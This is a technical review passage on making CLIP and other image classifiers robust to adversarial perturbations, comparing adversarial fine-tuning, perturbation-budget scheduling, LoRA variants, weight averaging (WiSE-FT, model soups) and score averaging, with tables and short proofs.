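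*Adversarial Prompt Tuning for Vision-Language Models* (2023) claims that its method, AdvPT, improves robustness by training prompts while leaving CLIP's weights unchanged. AdvPT stores the embeddings of attacked images, then tunes the prompt to match them to the right classes. The stored attacks don't adapt as the prompt changes, but a real attacker can make new ones. Li and colleagues tried a similar shortcut on their robust encoder by always attacking through "a photo of a" during training. Robust accuracy was 12.3%, compared with 20.2% when they renewed the attacks for the current prompt. AdvPT's gains therefore need to be tested against attacks made through the tuned prompt.

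### When adversarial fine-tuning needs a robust start

Hua and colleagues conclude that adversarial fine-tuning needs a robust pretrained model, and their CLIP results on Caltech256 support this. Full adversarial fine-tuning of the ordinary CLIP ViT-B/16 reached only 5.3% robust accuracy at 8/255, compared with 36.7% for the robust ImageNet ViT. LoRA gave 4.86% accuracy both with and without an attack, which suggests that the model predicted the same class for every image. On CIFAR-10, however, full fine-tuning of ordinary CLIP reached 45.3%, not far below the robust ViT's 51.6%.

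TeCoA and FARE also show that a robust start isn't always necessary, since both begin with ordinary CLIP weights. But they can train on more than a million ImageNet images, and neither uses a randomly initialized head. Hua and colleagues started from a random head and had 57 training images per class for Caltech256, so their result may apply mainly to small datasets with a new head.

Training a small number of parameters can also work from non-robust weights if there is enough data. Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *FullLoRA*, started with ordinary ImageNet transformers, not CLIP. FullLoRA keeps LoRA's low-rank update BA to a frozen weight matrix W but normalizes the update's input x:

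h = Wx + BA · LN(x)

LN is layer normalization, which rescales the features with learned factors. Yuan and colleagues added it because the normalization parameters differed especially strongly between ordinary and adversarially trained networks. They also put these modules in the layer that first processes the pixels and the head, as well as in the attention and feed-forward layers.

The table shows results for ViT-B in percent, with AutoAttack at 8/255. LoRA and FullLoRA train about 5 million parameters, while full fine-tuning trains about 85 million.

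| Dataset | Full fine-tuning: clean / robust | LoRA: clean / robust | FullLoRA: clean / robust |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 82.8 / 48.3 | 84.1 / 45.1 | 87.2 / 47.0 |
| Imagenette | 93.4 / 67.6 | 94.0 / 60.0 | 93.5 / 64.0 |
| ImageNet | 73.8 / 47.4 | 73.8 / 42.3 | 74.0 / 45.2 |

FullLoRA came close to full fine-tuning and took about a quarter less time. On CIFAR-10, its advantage over LoRA came almost entirely from higher clean accuracy, because the attack success rate was about 46% for both. On Imagenette and ImageNet, its attack success rate was also lower than LoRA's. Yuan and colleagues' datasets all have at least 500 training images per class, so these results don't show that FullLoRA would avoid the failure that Hua and colleagues saw on Caltech256.

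### Raising the attack budget gradually

When adversarial fine-tuning starts from non-robust weights on a small dataset, gradually increasing the perturbation budget during training can prevent it from failing. Ngnawé, Heuillet and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Fine-Tuning from Non-Robust Pretrained Models*, found that training at a fixed budget delayed learning of the new task. At a budget of 4/255, validation accuracy first passed 5% after about 10 passes over Caltech256, 25 over Stanford Cars and more than 30 over the aircraft dataset. Longer delays were associated with lower final accuracy.

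A likely reason is that training can initially lower the adversarial loss by making the model ignore the image. A classifier that gives 196 car models equal probability has a cross-entropy loss of log 196, or about 5.3, whereas one that the attack makes confidently wrong can have a much higher loss.

Epsilon-Scheduling, a method from Ngnawé and colleagues, trains for 50 passes. The first 12 use clean images, then the perturbation budget rises linearly until pass 37 and stays at its full value. With a target of 4/255, the budget grows by 0.16/255 per pass, slightly less than DeepFool's median perturbation for text-prompt ViT-B/32. The first attacks therefore probably leave a fair number of images correctly classified, and the model can keep learning from them.

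The table shows clean and robust accuracy for a CLIP ViT-B/16 from OpenCLIP with a new head. Training and testing both used a perturbation budget of 4/255, and the test attack was ten-step APGD.

| Dataset | Fixed budget: clean / robust | Scheduled budget: clean / robust |
|---|---|---|
| Aircraft | 5.0 / 3.3 | 69.8 / 33.9 |
| Caltech256 | 31.9 / 15.5 | 74.8 / 46.6 |
| Stanford Cars | 4.9 / 3.0 | 86.7 / 58.6 |
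| CUB-200 | 14.0 / 3.6 | 74.4 / 35.7 |
| Stanford Dogs | 7.9 / 3.3 | 63.2 / 20.9 |

The gains are large on every dataset, although better settings might have improved some of the fixed-budget runs. The team tuned the learning rate and weight decay for fixed-budget training and reused them for the schedule, but each search lasted only 30 minutes, while a single run could take up to an hour. They also checked a few Swin models with AutoAttack, which lowered the robust accuracy of those trained with the schedule by only about one point, but they published no such check for CLIP.

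The perturbation budget has to increase gradually. On Stanford Cars with Swin, switching straight from clean images to a budget of 4/255 after 12 passes left 1.9% clean accuracy and 1.4% robust accuracy. Raising the budget steadily over all 50 passes, with no clean phase, gave 82.3% and 40.3%, close to the 84.7% and 43.2% from the standard schedule.

Scheduling the perturbation budget can reduce robust accuracy when the encoder is already robust. On the aircraft dataset, a robust ImageNet ViT reached 43.3% robust accuracy with a fixed budget and 34.8% with the schedule, while clean accuracy barely changed. The schedule's 12 clean passes may have erased some of the inherited robustness, though the schedule also leaves less time to train at the full budget.

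Scheduling made ordinary CLIP competitive with that robust ViT on some tasks. The scheduled CLIP ViT was more robust on Stanford Cars (58.6% against 49.3%), but less robust on aircraft (33.9% against 43.3%) and Caltech256 (46.6% against 57.7%).

On Stanford Dogs, starting from a robust encoder helped far more than scheduling. Ngnawé and colleagues' ordinary Swin-B reached 24.3% robust accuracy at 4/255 with scheduling, while Hua and colleagues' adversarial probe on a frozen robust Swin-B reached 73.5% at the same budget under the stronger AutoAttack. Both encoders were pretrained on ImageNet, which includes dogs, but only the robust one was trained on adversarial images of them.

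## Averaging the weights of two models

Fine-tuning CLIP on one task usually lowers its accuracy on others. A popular remedy is to average each fine-tuned weight with the corresponding original weight, which requires no further training. This restores much of the accuracy that CLIP loses on unfamiliar kinds of images. Whether it also makes the model harder to fool depends mostly on which two models are averaged.

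### WiSE-FT

Wortsman and colleagues call their version WiSE-FT (weight-space ensembles for fine-tuning). Let θ₀ be all the weights of the text-prompt classifier, including its head, and θ₁ the weights after ordinary fine-tuning. The blended model has the weights

θ_α = (1 − α) θ₀ + α θ₁

where the mixing coefficient α lies between 0 and 1. Rearranged, this is θ₀ + α(θ₁ − θ₀), so α is the share of the fine-tuning update that the developer keeps. The result is a single network that costs no more to run than either endpoint, and trying another α takes no training.

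The table shows accuracy in percent for ViT-L/14@336px. "Shifted" is the average over five test sets, such as sketches and unusual viewpoints.

| α | Whole model fine-tuned: ImageNet | Whole model fine-tuned: shifted | Linear probe: ImageNet | Linear probe: shifted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 76.6 | 73.3 | 76.6 | 73.4 |
| 0.25 | 84.2 | 77.1 | 80.8 | 75.3 |
| 0.5 | 86.8 | 76.9 | 83.7 | 75.9 |
| 0.75 | 87.0 | 74.1 | 85.1 | 75.1 |
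| 1 | 86.2 | 68.6 | 85.2 | 72.6 |

When the whole model was fine-tuned, the halfway blend was more accurate than both the original and the fine-tuned model on ImageNet and on the shifted sets. On ImageNet-A, where fine-tuning had reduced accuracy the most, the blend scored 79.9%, slightly more than the original CLIP. Wortsman and colleagues report gains over earlier methods of 4 to 6 points on the shifted sets and 1.6 points on ImageNet. On the smaller ViT-B/16, stopping the fine-tuning early or lowering the learning rate gave worse trade-offs than blending did.

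*Interpreting CLIP* (2023) supports the basic finding. It applied the same procedure to many CLIP models, and blends of those from OpenAI and LAION often outperformed both endpoints on shifted images. In *In Search of the Successful Interpolation*, Abdollahpour asks when blending works and studies the role of sharpness, which is how quickly the loss rises as the weights change.

Wortsman and colleagues use "robust" in their paper's title to mean robust only to natural distribution shift, which they consider more representative of the real world when there is no active adversary.

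Their explanation suggests that the gains may not extend to attacks. When two heads on one encoder disagree, their average follows the one with the larger margin. Wortsman and colleagues found that the text-prompt head had larger margins on shifted images and the linear probe had larger ones on ImageNet, so the average tended to follow the more accurate head. If a sketch gives the text-prompt head a margin of 4 for the correct class and the probe a margin of −1, the halfway blend has a margin of 1.5 and gets the sketch right. An attack can break this pattern by making one head confidently wrong. If it pushes the text-prompt head's margin to −15 while the probe's stays at 3, the blend has a margin of −6 and gets the image wrong.

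### Two heads on one frozen encoder

If the two models differ only in their heads, the blend comes with a guarantee. For any image z, attacked or not,

g(z)ᵀ[(1 − α)W₀ + αW₁] = (1 − α) g(z)ᵀW₀ + α g(z)ᵀW₁

so averaging the weights averages the scores. Let m₀(z) and m₁(z) be the two heads' margins for the correct class k over the same rival j. The blend's margin is

m_α(z) = (1 − α) m₀(z) + α m₁(z)

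Now suppose that z fools the blend and α is strictly between 0 and 1. Then m_α(z) is zero or negative for some rival j (counting ties as errors). The average of two positive numbers is positive, so at least one of the heads must have a margin of zero or less over that rival, and z fools that head too. An image that both heads withstand at a given budget is therefore one that the blend withstands. In terms of the smallest successful perturbation,

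r_α(x) ≥ min( r₀(x), r₁(x) )

The proof doesn't approximate the encoder as linear, so it holds at every budget. It also holds if one head normalizes the embedding and the other doesn't, because the margins still have positive weights in the average, even if those weights vary from image to image.

The scale of the scores affects which head dominates. A head whose scores are ten times as large as the other's has ten elevenths of the influence at α = 0.5. Wortsman and colleagues allowed for this by multiplying the text embeddings by CLIP's temperature factor before fine-tuning. For ALIGN, another image–text model, they rescaled the zero-shot weights on ImageNet before averaging.

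The inequality is useful for checking attacks. Every adversarial image for the blend must also be adversarial for at least one of the two heads. So if an attack on the blend finds a smaller perturbation than the attacks on the two heads did, at least one of the attacks on the heads missed a smaller one.

The guarantee is useful as a defence only to the extent that both heads are robust. Text-prompt CLIP withstands almost no attacks at 2/255, so both heads withstand attacks on almost no images at that budget. At 0.1/255, they may both do so on many images.

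### How a blended head can outlast both of its parents

The blend can do better than the minimum in the inequality, which is only a lower limit. For example, suppose there are two groups of pixels and two heads that each start with a margin of 2. Raising the first group by one unit adds 3 to head A's margin and subtracts 1 from head B's. Raising the second group does the reverse. The attacker can move each group up or down by 0.75.

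| Target of the attack | Head A's margin | Head B's margin | Blend's margin (α = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Head A | −1 | 5 | 2 |
| Head B | 5 | −1 | 2 |
| Blend | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Each original head fails once the attack budget exceeds 0.5, but the averaged head withstands attacks until the budget reaches 1. Attacks made for one original head don't affect the averaged head at all, and even an attack made for the averaged head is unsuccessful at a budget of 0.75.

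Averaging the heads helps because they respond to the same pixels in opposite ways. If head A depended only on the first group of pixels and head B only on the second, averaging wouldn't help, because the attacker could change both groups at once. An ℓ∞ budget limits how much each pixel value can change, but not how many values can change.

A rough formula shows how much disagreement is necessary. Assume that the two heads have equal margins and equally large pixel gradients, whose entries follow a bell curve and have correlation ρ. To first order, the halfway blend then has

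r_α ≈ r · √( 2 / (1 + ρ) )

where r is the smallest successful perturbation for either head alone. With unrelated gradients (ρ = 0), the blend withstands 41% more. With ρ = 0.9, it withstands less than 3% more.

A shared encoder tends to push ρ towards 1. The two gradients are J(x)ᵀd₀ and J(x)ᵀd₁, where d₀ and d₁ are the differences between class vectors within each head. Salman and colleagues found that pixel changes move the embedding much faster along a few directions than along the rest. Suppose the encoder responds ten times as strongly to one embedding direction as to two others, and each direction has a separate pattern of pixels. If d₀ = (1, 3, 0) and d₁ = (1, 0, 3), the heads have a cosine similarity of only 0.1. Their pixel gradients are (10, 3, 0) and (10, 0, 3), with a cosine similarity of 0.92. By the formula, blending these heads would raise r by about 2%.

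The gradients would cancel only if the strong direction were evidence for the correct class under one head and evidence against it under the other. That can happen for particular images and rivals, but it is probably uncommon because both heads must distinguish the same classes. Wortsman and colleagues found that the text-prompt and fine-tuned classifiers make different mistakes on clean images, but different mistakes don't imply opposing gradients. ρ could be measured directly with one backward pass per head.

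### Why the guarantee fails for averaged encoders

When fine-tuning changes the encoder, averaging the weights no longer averages the scores. A very small network is enough to show that the guarantee fails. Let t be a change that the attacker makes to the image. The first layer multiplies it by u, the second multiplies the result by v, and the margin is

m = 2 + u · v · t

One model has u = 4 and v = 0, and the other has u = 0 and v = 4. Each blocks the fragile signal at a different layer, so u · v is zero and no attack has any effect. Averaging their weights gives u = v = 2, which lets the signal through and makes the margin 2 + 4t. The averaged model is just as accurate on clean images, but an attacker with a budget above 0.5 can fool it.

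Averaging can also help in a way that the two models' scores would not predict. If one model has u = v = 2 and the other has u = v = −2, both have a margin of 2 + 4t and are equally easy to fool, but their average has u = v = 0 and is immune.

According to Wortsman and colleagues, averaging the weights of two networks trained separately from random starting weights typically gives a model no more accurate than an untrained network. CLIP blends avoid this because fine-tuning starts from θ₀ and apparently stays in a region where accuracy remains high along the straight line to θ₁. That observation covers only clean images, including naturally shifted ones, and does not show how the smallest successful perturbation changes along the line.

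Wortsman and colleagues also prove when the two kinds of averaging coincide. If the scores are a linear function of the weights everywhere between θ₀ and θ₁, then

f(x, θ_α) = f(x, θ₀) + α [ f(x, θ₁) − f(x, θ₀) ] = (1 − α) f(x, θ₀) + α f(x, θ₁)

The blend's margin must equal the average of the two models' margins on every attacked image within the budget, not only on natural ones, for this equality to restore the guarantee. Approximate equality can also be enough. If the two never differ by more than η on attacked images, the attack fails when the average stays above η for every permitted perturbation and every rival class. In practice, averaging weights and averaging outputs give different accuracies, so η isn't zero for real CLIP models, and an attacker can look for images where the difference is large.

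### Blends of two ordinary CLIP models under attack

No published work seems to test a WiSE-FT blend of two non-robust CLIP models under PGD or AutoAttack. The closest is probably *Data Poisoning Won't Save You From Facial Recognition* (2021), which fine-tunes CLIP's ViT-B/32 on two face datasets for 50 epochs and then blends the result with the original weights. It studies people who alter their own photos to disrupt facial recognition systems later trained on those photos. They must alter the photos before the system exists, so they can't tailor the changes to the blend's weights.

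The missing experiment needs little new training:

1. Fine-tune a ViT-B/32 on clean images, starting from the text-prompt head, and build blends at α = 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1.
2. Attack every blend through its own weights with AutoAttack, at budgets from about 0.05/255 to 1/255, and estimate r(x) for each image.
3. Compare r(x) on images that all the blends classify correctly before the attack.
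4. Repeat the test with a text-prompt head and a linear probe on a frozen encoder, where the proof provides a check on the attacks.
5. Include a few checkpoints from early in fine-tuning, since they are the obvious alternative to blending.

Step 3 matters because blending can raise clean accuracy, and robust accuracy along with it. On Stanford Cars, for example, the halfway blend scored 93.3% on clean images, compared with 91.6% after fine-tuning alone.

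Plain PGD would be especially misleading here. Yu and colleagues measured a large gain with PGD after ordinary fine-tuning, but it disappeared under AutoAttack. Accuracy under PGD would probably rise with α in the same way, making it seem that keeping more of the fine-tuning update makes CLIP more robust.

Any blend is unlikely to do well at 1/255, which is about five times the median perturbation that DeepFool needed for the text-prompt model. Results at smaller budgets are harder to predict. r(x) could conceivably peak between the endpoints, since accuracy on natural shifts does, and Xing and colleagues found that clean fine-tuning made the encoder somewhat less sensitive to random noise.

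### Blending CLIP with a robust copy

If θ₁ comes from adversarial fine-tuning, it has some robustness to trade against clean accuracy. Small values of α should keep clean accuracy close to the original CLIP's, and values near 1 should keep most of the fine-tuned model's robustness. The developer could choose the balance for each application after training.

Sibo Wang and colleagues used this kind of interpolation as a baseline for PMG-AFT, which keeps the new model close to the original by adding terms to the training loss. PMG-AFT had higher average clean accuracy over 16 datasets than interpolation, and higher average robust accuracy. They argue that interpolation only limits how far the weights move and isn't designed to improve robust accuracy on new datasets.

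This comparison is limited because the figure shows interpolation at only one point, not how the two accuracies change with α. The main text also doesn't give the mixing coefficient or identify the robust endpoint. PMG-AFT can't beat every point on the interpolation curve on both measures, because the curve starts at the original CLIP, which had 60.0% clean accuracy compared with PMG-AFT's 55.7%. The developer could also interpolate between PMG-AFT's weights and the original ones.

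A coin toss provides a useful standard for judging any blend. Suppose a system uses the robust model with probability α and the original CLIP otherwise, and the attacker has to choose the perturbation before the toss. Its expected clean accuracy is the weighted average of the two clean accuracies, and its expected robust accuracy is at least the weighted average of the two robust accuracies. Wortsman and colleagues used the same standard for natural shifts, where WiSE-FT exceeded it at every α. (The coin toss is a poor defence in practice, because an attacker who can submit the same image repeatedly will eventually meet the weaker model.)

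In Sibo Wang and colleagues' results, choosing at random between TeCoA (with probability α = 0.33) and the original CLIP would match PMG-AFT's clean accuracy of 55.7%. This would give a robust accuracy of about 4.6% under AutoAttack at 1/255, compared with 17.9% for PMG-AFT. TeCoA alone had only 10.3%, so a model that averages the weights of TeCoA and the original CLIP would have to be considerably more robust than TeCoA to match PMG-AFT.

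Changing the training budget is another way to set the trade-off, and it is also a strong baseline. Schlarmann and colleagues trained FARE on ViT-L/14 at both 2/255 and 4/255 for this purpose. The table compares the 2/255 version with an even coin toss between the original CLIP and the 4/255 version. It shows average accuracies in percent over the 13 datasets other than ImageNet, and the robust accuracies for the coin toss are the lower limits described above.

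| Model | Clean | Robust at 2/255 | Robust at 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 73.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| FARE, trained at 4/255 | 61.1 | 45.9 | 32.4 |
| Even coin toss between these two | 67.1 | 23.0 | 16.2 |
| FARE, trained at 2/255 | 67.0 | 43.1 | 20.5 |

At the same clean accuracy, training at the smaller budget gave almost twice the robust accuracy of the coin toss at 2/255. Apart from the convenience of not retraining, a blend of the two models' weights would be worth using only if it beat the coin toss by a similar margin.

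Recent methods for robust CLIP mostly use the original model to guide training. AGFT, for example, replaces one-hot labels with softened class probabilities from the original CLIP, according to *Textual Response-Aware Guidance for Zero-Shot Adversarial Robustness of Vision-Language Models*. These methods set the balance between robustness and clean accuracy during training, so a developer who later wants a different balance has to retrain the model or interpolate the weights.

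Better evidence that interpolation preserves robustness comes from classifiers that were already robust. *Improving Generalization of Adversarial Training via Robust Critical Fine Tuning* (Zhu, 2023) describes RiFT, a method that estimates how much an adversarially trained network's robustness depends on each module. RiFT picks a module that matters little to robustness and fine-tunes it on clean images. It then interpolates between the old and new weights, looking for the point that gains the most accuracy without reducing robustness. Accuracy on ordinary and shifted images rose by around 2%, while adversarial robustness stayed the same or improved.

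RiFT limits the risk because the two models it averages differ in only one module, and the developer measures robustness before choosing a blend. If that module were the linear head, the proof for two heads would also apply. WiSE-FT changes the whole network and usually sets α to 0.5 without testing the blend against any attacks.

### Soups of models with different kinds of robustness

A model soup is an average of several models' weights. In *Seasoning Model Soups for Robustness to Adversarial and Natural Distribution Shifts*, Croce, Rebuffi and colleagues (2023) made soups from classifiers that resist different kinds of attack. The experiments used a convolutional network (WideResNet-28-10) on CIFAR-10, and a ResNet-50 and a ViT-B/16 on ImageNet. None of the classifiers was a CLIP model.

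The ℓ∞, ℓ₂ and ℓ₁ attacks differ in how they measure the size of a perturbation. An ℓ₂ attack limits the square root of the sum of squared changes, and an ℓ₁ attack limits the sum of absolute changes. An ℓ₁ attack can change a few pixels by a large amount, which the ℓ∞ limit forbids. Adversarial training against one kind of attack therefore often leaves a model vulnerable to the others. On CIFAR-10, the limits were 8/255 for ℓ∞, 128/255 for ℓ₂ and 12 for ℓ₁.

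Croce and colleagues trained one model against a single kind of attack. They then made copies and fine-tuned each against another kind, for ten passes over CIFAR-10 or between a third of a pass and three passes over ImageNet. They averaged the weights in different proportions and tested the resulting models with 40 steps of APGD.

On CIFAR-10, moving the weights from the ℓ∞ model towards its ℓ₁ copy gradually lowered robust accuracy against ℓ∞ attacks and raised it against ℓ₁ attacks. When the kinds of attack were more similar, some soups were more robust than either of the models they averaged. In the three-model soups, an intermediate mixture resisted ℓ₂ attacks better than the model fine-tuned against them.

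Training against all the attacks at once still works better when a model has to resist every one of them. On CIFAR-10, a soup classified 42.0% of images correctly under all three kinds of attack, compared with 47.2% for a model trained on the most damaging of the three for each image. The soup is more flexible, because changing the balance between attacks takes no further training.

Starting from the same robust model matters for two reasons. First, the copies begin with identical weights, so after a short fine-tuning each unit in one copy still has a counterpart in the others. Without this match, averaging would mix units that do unrelated things. Second, a model that already resists one kind of attack can learn to resist another within a few passes over the data, whereas Croce and colleagues note that such short fine-tuning doesn't work well from an ordinary classifier. Longer fine-tuning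 might make an ordinary classifier robust, but it would also move the copies' weights further apart.

One of their ImageNet experiments resembles averaging CLIP with a robust copy. They took the robust ViT-B/16, fine-tuned a copy on clean images, and averaged the two. Adjusting the mixing coefficient let them trade clean accuracy for robust accuracy smoothly. TeCoA and FARE work in the opposite order, starting from CLIP's ordinary weights and making them robust. In each pair, one model was fine-tuned from the other, so their weights probably correspond well enough to average. But CLIP's robust copies have to gain all their robustness during fine-tuning, which may require larger weight changes than losing some of it.

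The best mixture sometimes lay outside the range between the two models. On ImageNet, the highest robustness to ℓ∞ attacks came from a weight above 1 on the ℓ∞ model and a negative weight on its ℓ₂ copy. On CIFAR-10, the best mixture lay between the models, with weights of 0.9 and 0.1. Extrapolating in the same way for CLIP would mean setting α above 1, which amplifies the changes that adversarial fine-tuning made. Testing this would take little compute, but the larger α would probably reduce clean accuracy further.

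### Averaging scores instead of weights

A developer can also run both models and average their scores. This doubles the computation for each classification, but it works for models with different architectures and restores the guarantee that any image fooling the combined system also fools at least one of the models. The proof for two heads relies only on the margins being averaged, so it holds whatever encoders the models use.

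Score averaging works well on natural shifts. Wortsman and colleagues averaged the scores of zero-shot CLIP with those of an independently trained EfficientNet-B6. At α = 0.5, average accuracy on the shifted sets was 75.9%, compared with 62.3% for the EfficientNet alone, and ImageNet accuracy fell only from 86.5% to 86.2%.

Unrelated models have less similar pixel gradients than two heads on one encoder, but the benefit of combining them grows slowly with their number. If N models have equal margins, equally sensitive scores and unrelated gradients, the earlier estimate generalizes to a √N-fold increase in the smallest successful perturbation. Raising it from 0.2/255 to 2/255 would take about 100 unrelated models. Real models trained on similar photographs have partly similar gradients, so the number would be higher.

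Pairing CLIP with a robust copy raises a different problem. Suppose an attacked image gives the robust copy a margin of 2 for the correct class but gives the original CLIP a margin of −18. The average is correct only if

2α > 18(1 − α)

so the robust copy needs more than 90% of the weight. Numbers of this size are plausible. One attack in Waseda and colleagues' tests lowered the average similarity between an image and its class label by 0.165, which takes 16.5 points off the correct class's score at a temperature factor of 100.

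Averaging the weights might avoid some of this, because it can reduce the encoder's sensitivity at every layer. Suppose adversarial fine-tuning cuts the response to the attack by 22% at each of an encoder's 12 layers, which reduces the total response by a factor of 20. If every model has the same clean margin, r would rise from 0.2/255 to 4/255. Averaging the weights halfway cuts each layer's response by 11%, and these reductions multiply across the layers. Averaging the scores instead averages the two models' total responses, so most of the result comes from the original model's larger response. The table shows r for both methods, in units of 1/255.

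| α | Weights averaged | Scores averaged |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 0.5 | 0.81 | 0.38 |
| 0.75 | 1.76 | 0.70 |
| 0.9 | 2.86 | 1.38 |
| 1 | 4.00 | 4.00 |

This toy encoder assumes that fine-tuning dampens every layer equally and that both models react to the same pixels in the same way. If fine-tuning changes different layers in different models, two immune models can have a vulnerable average, as in the earlier example. Still, the calculation suggests why averaging weights could give a gradual trade-off, while averaging scores gives little robustness until α is close to 1.

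Averaging probabilities instead of raw scores also limits how much one badly fooled model can change the combined prediction. Suppose the robust copy gives the correct class a probability of 0.70 and the rival class 0.095, which corresponds to the same margin of 2. Even if the original CLIP gives the rival a probability of 1, the average is correct once α exceeds about 0.62, compared with 0.9 for raw scores. On natural shifts, Wortsman and colleagues found that averaging the probabilities of two heads performed about as well as averaging their weights. Averaging probabilities might also make a robust copy of CLIP more useful in combination with the original, but a test would have to attack the combined output, since an image made to fool one model alone is made without regard to the other's predictions.
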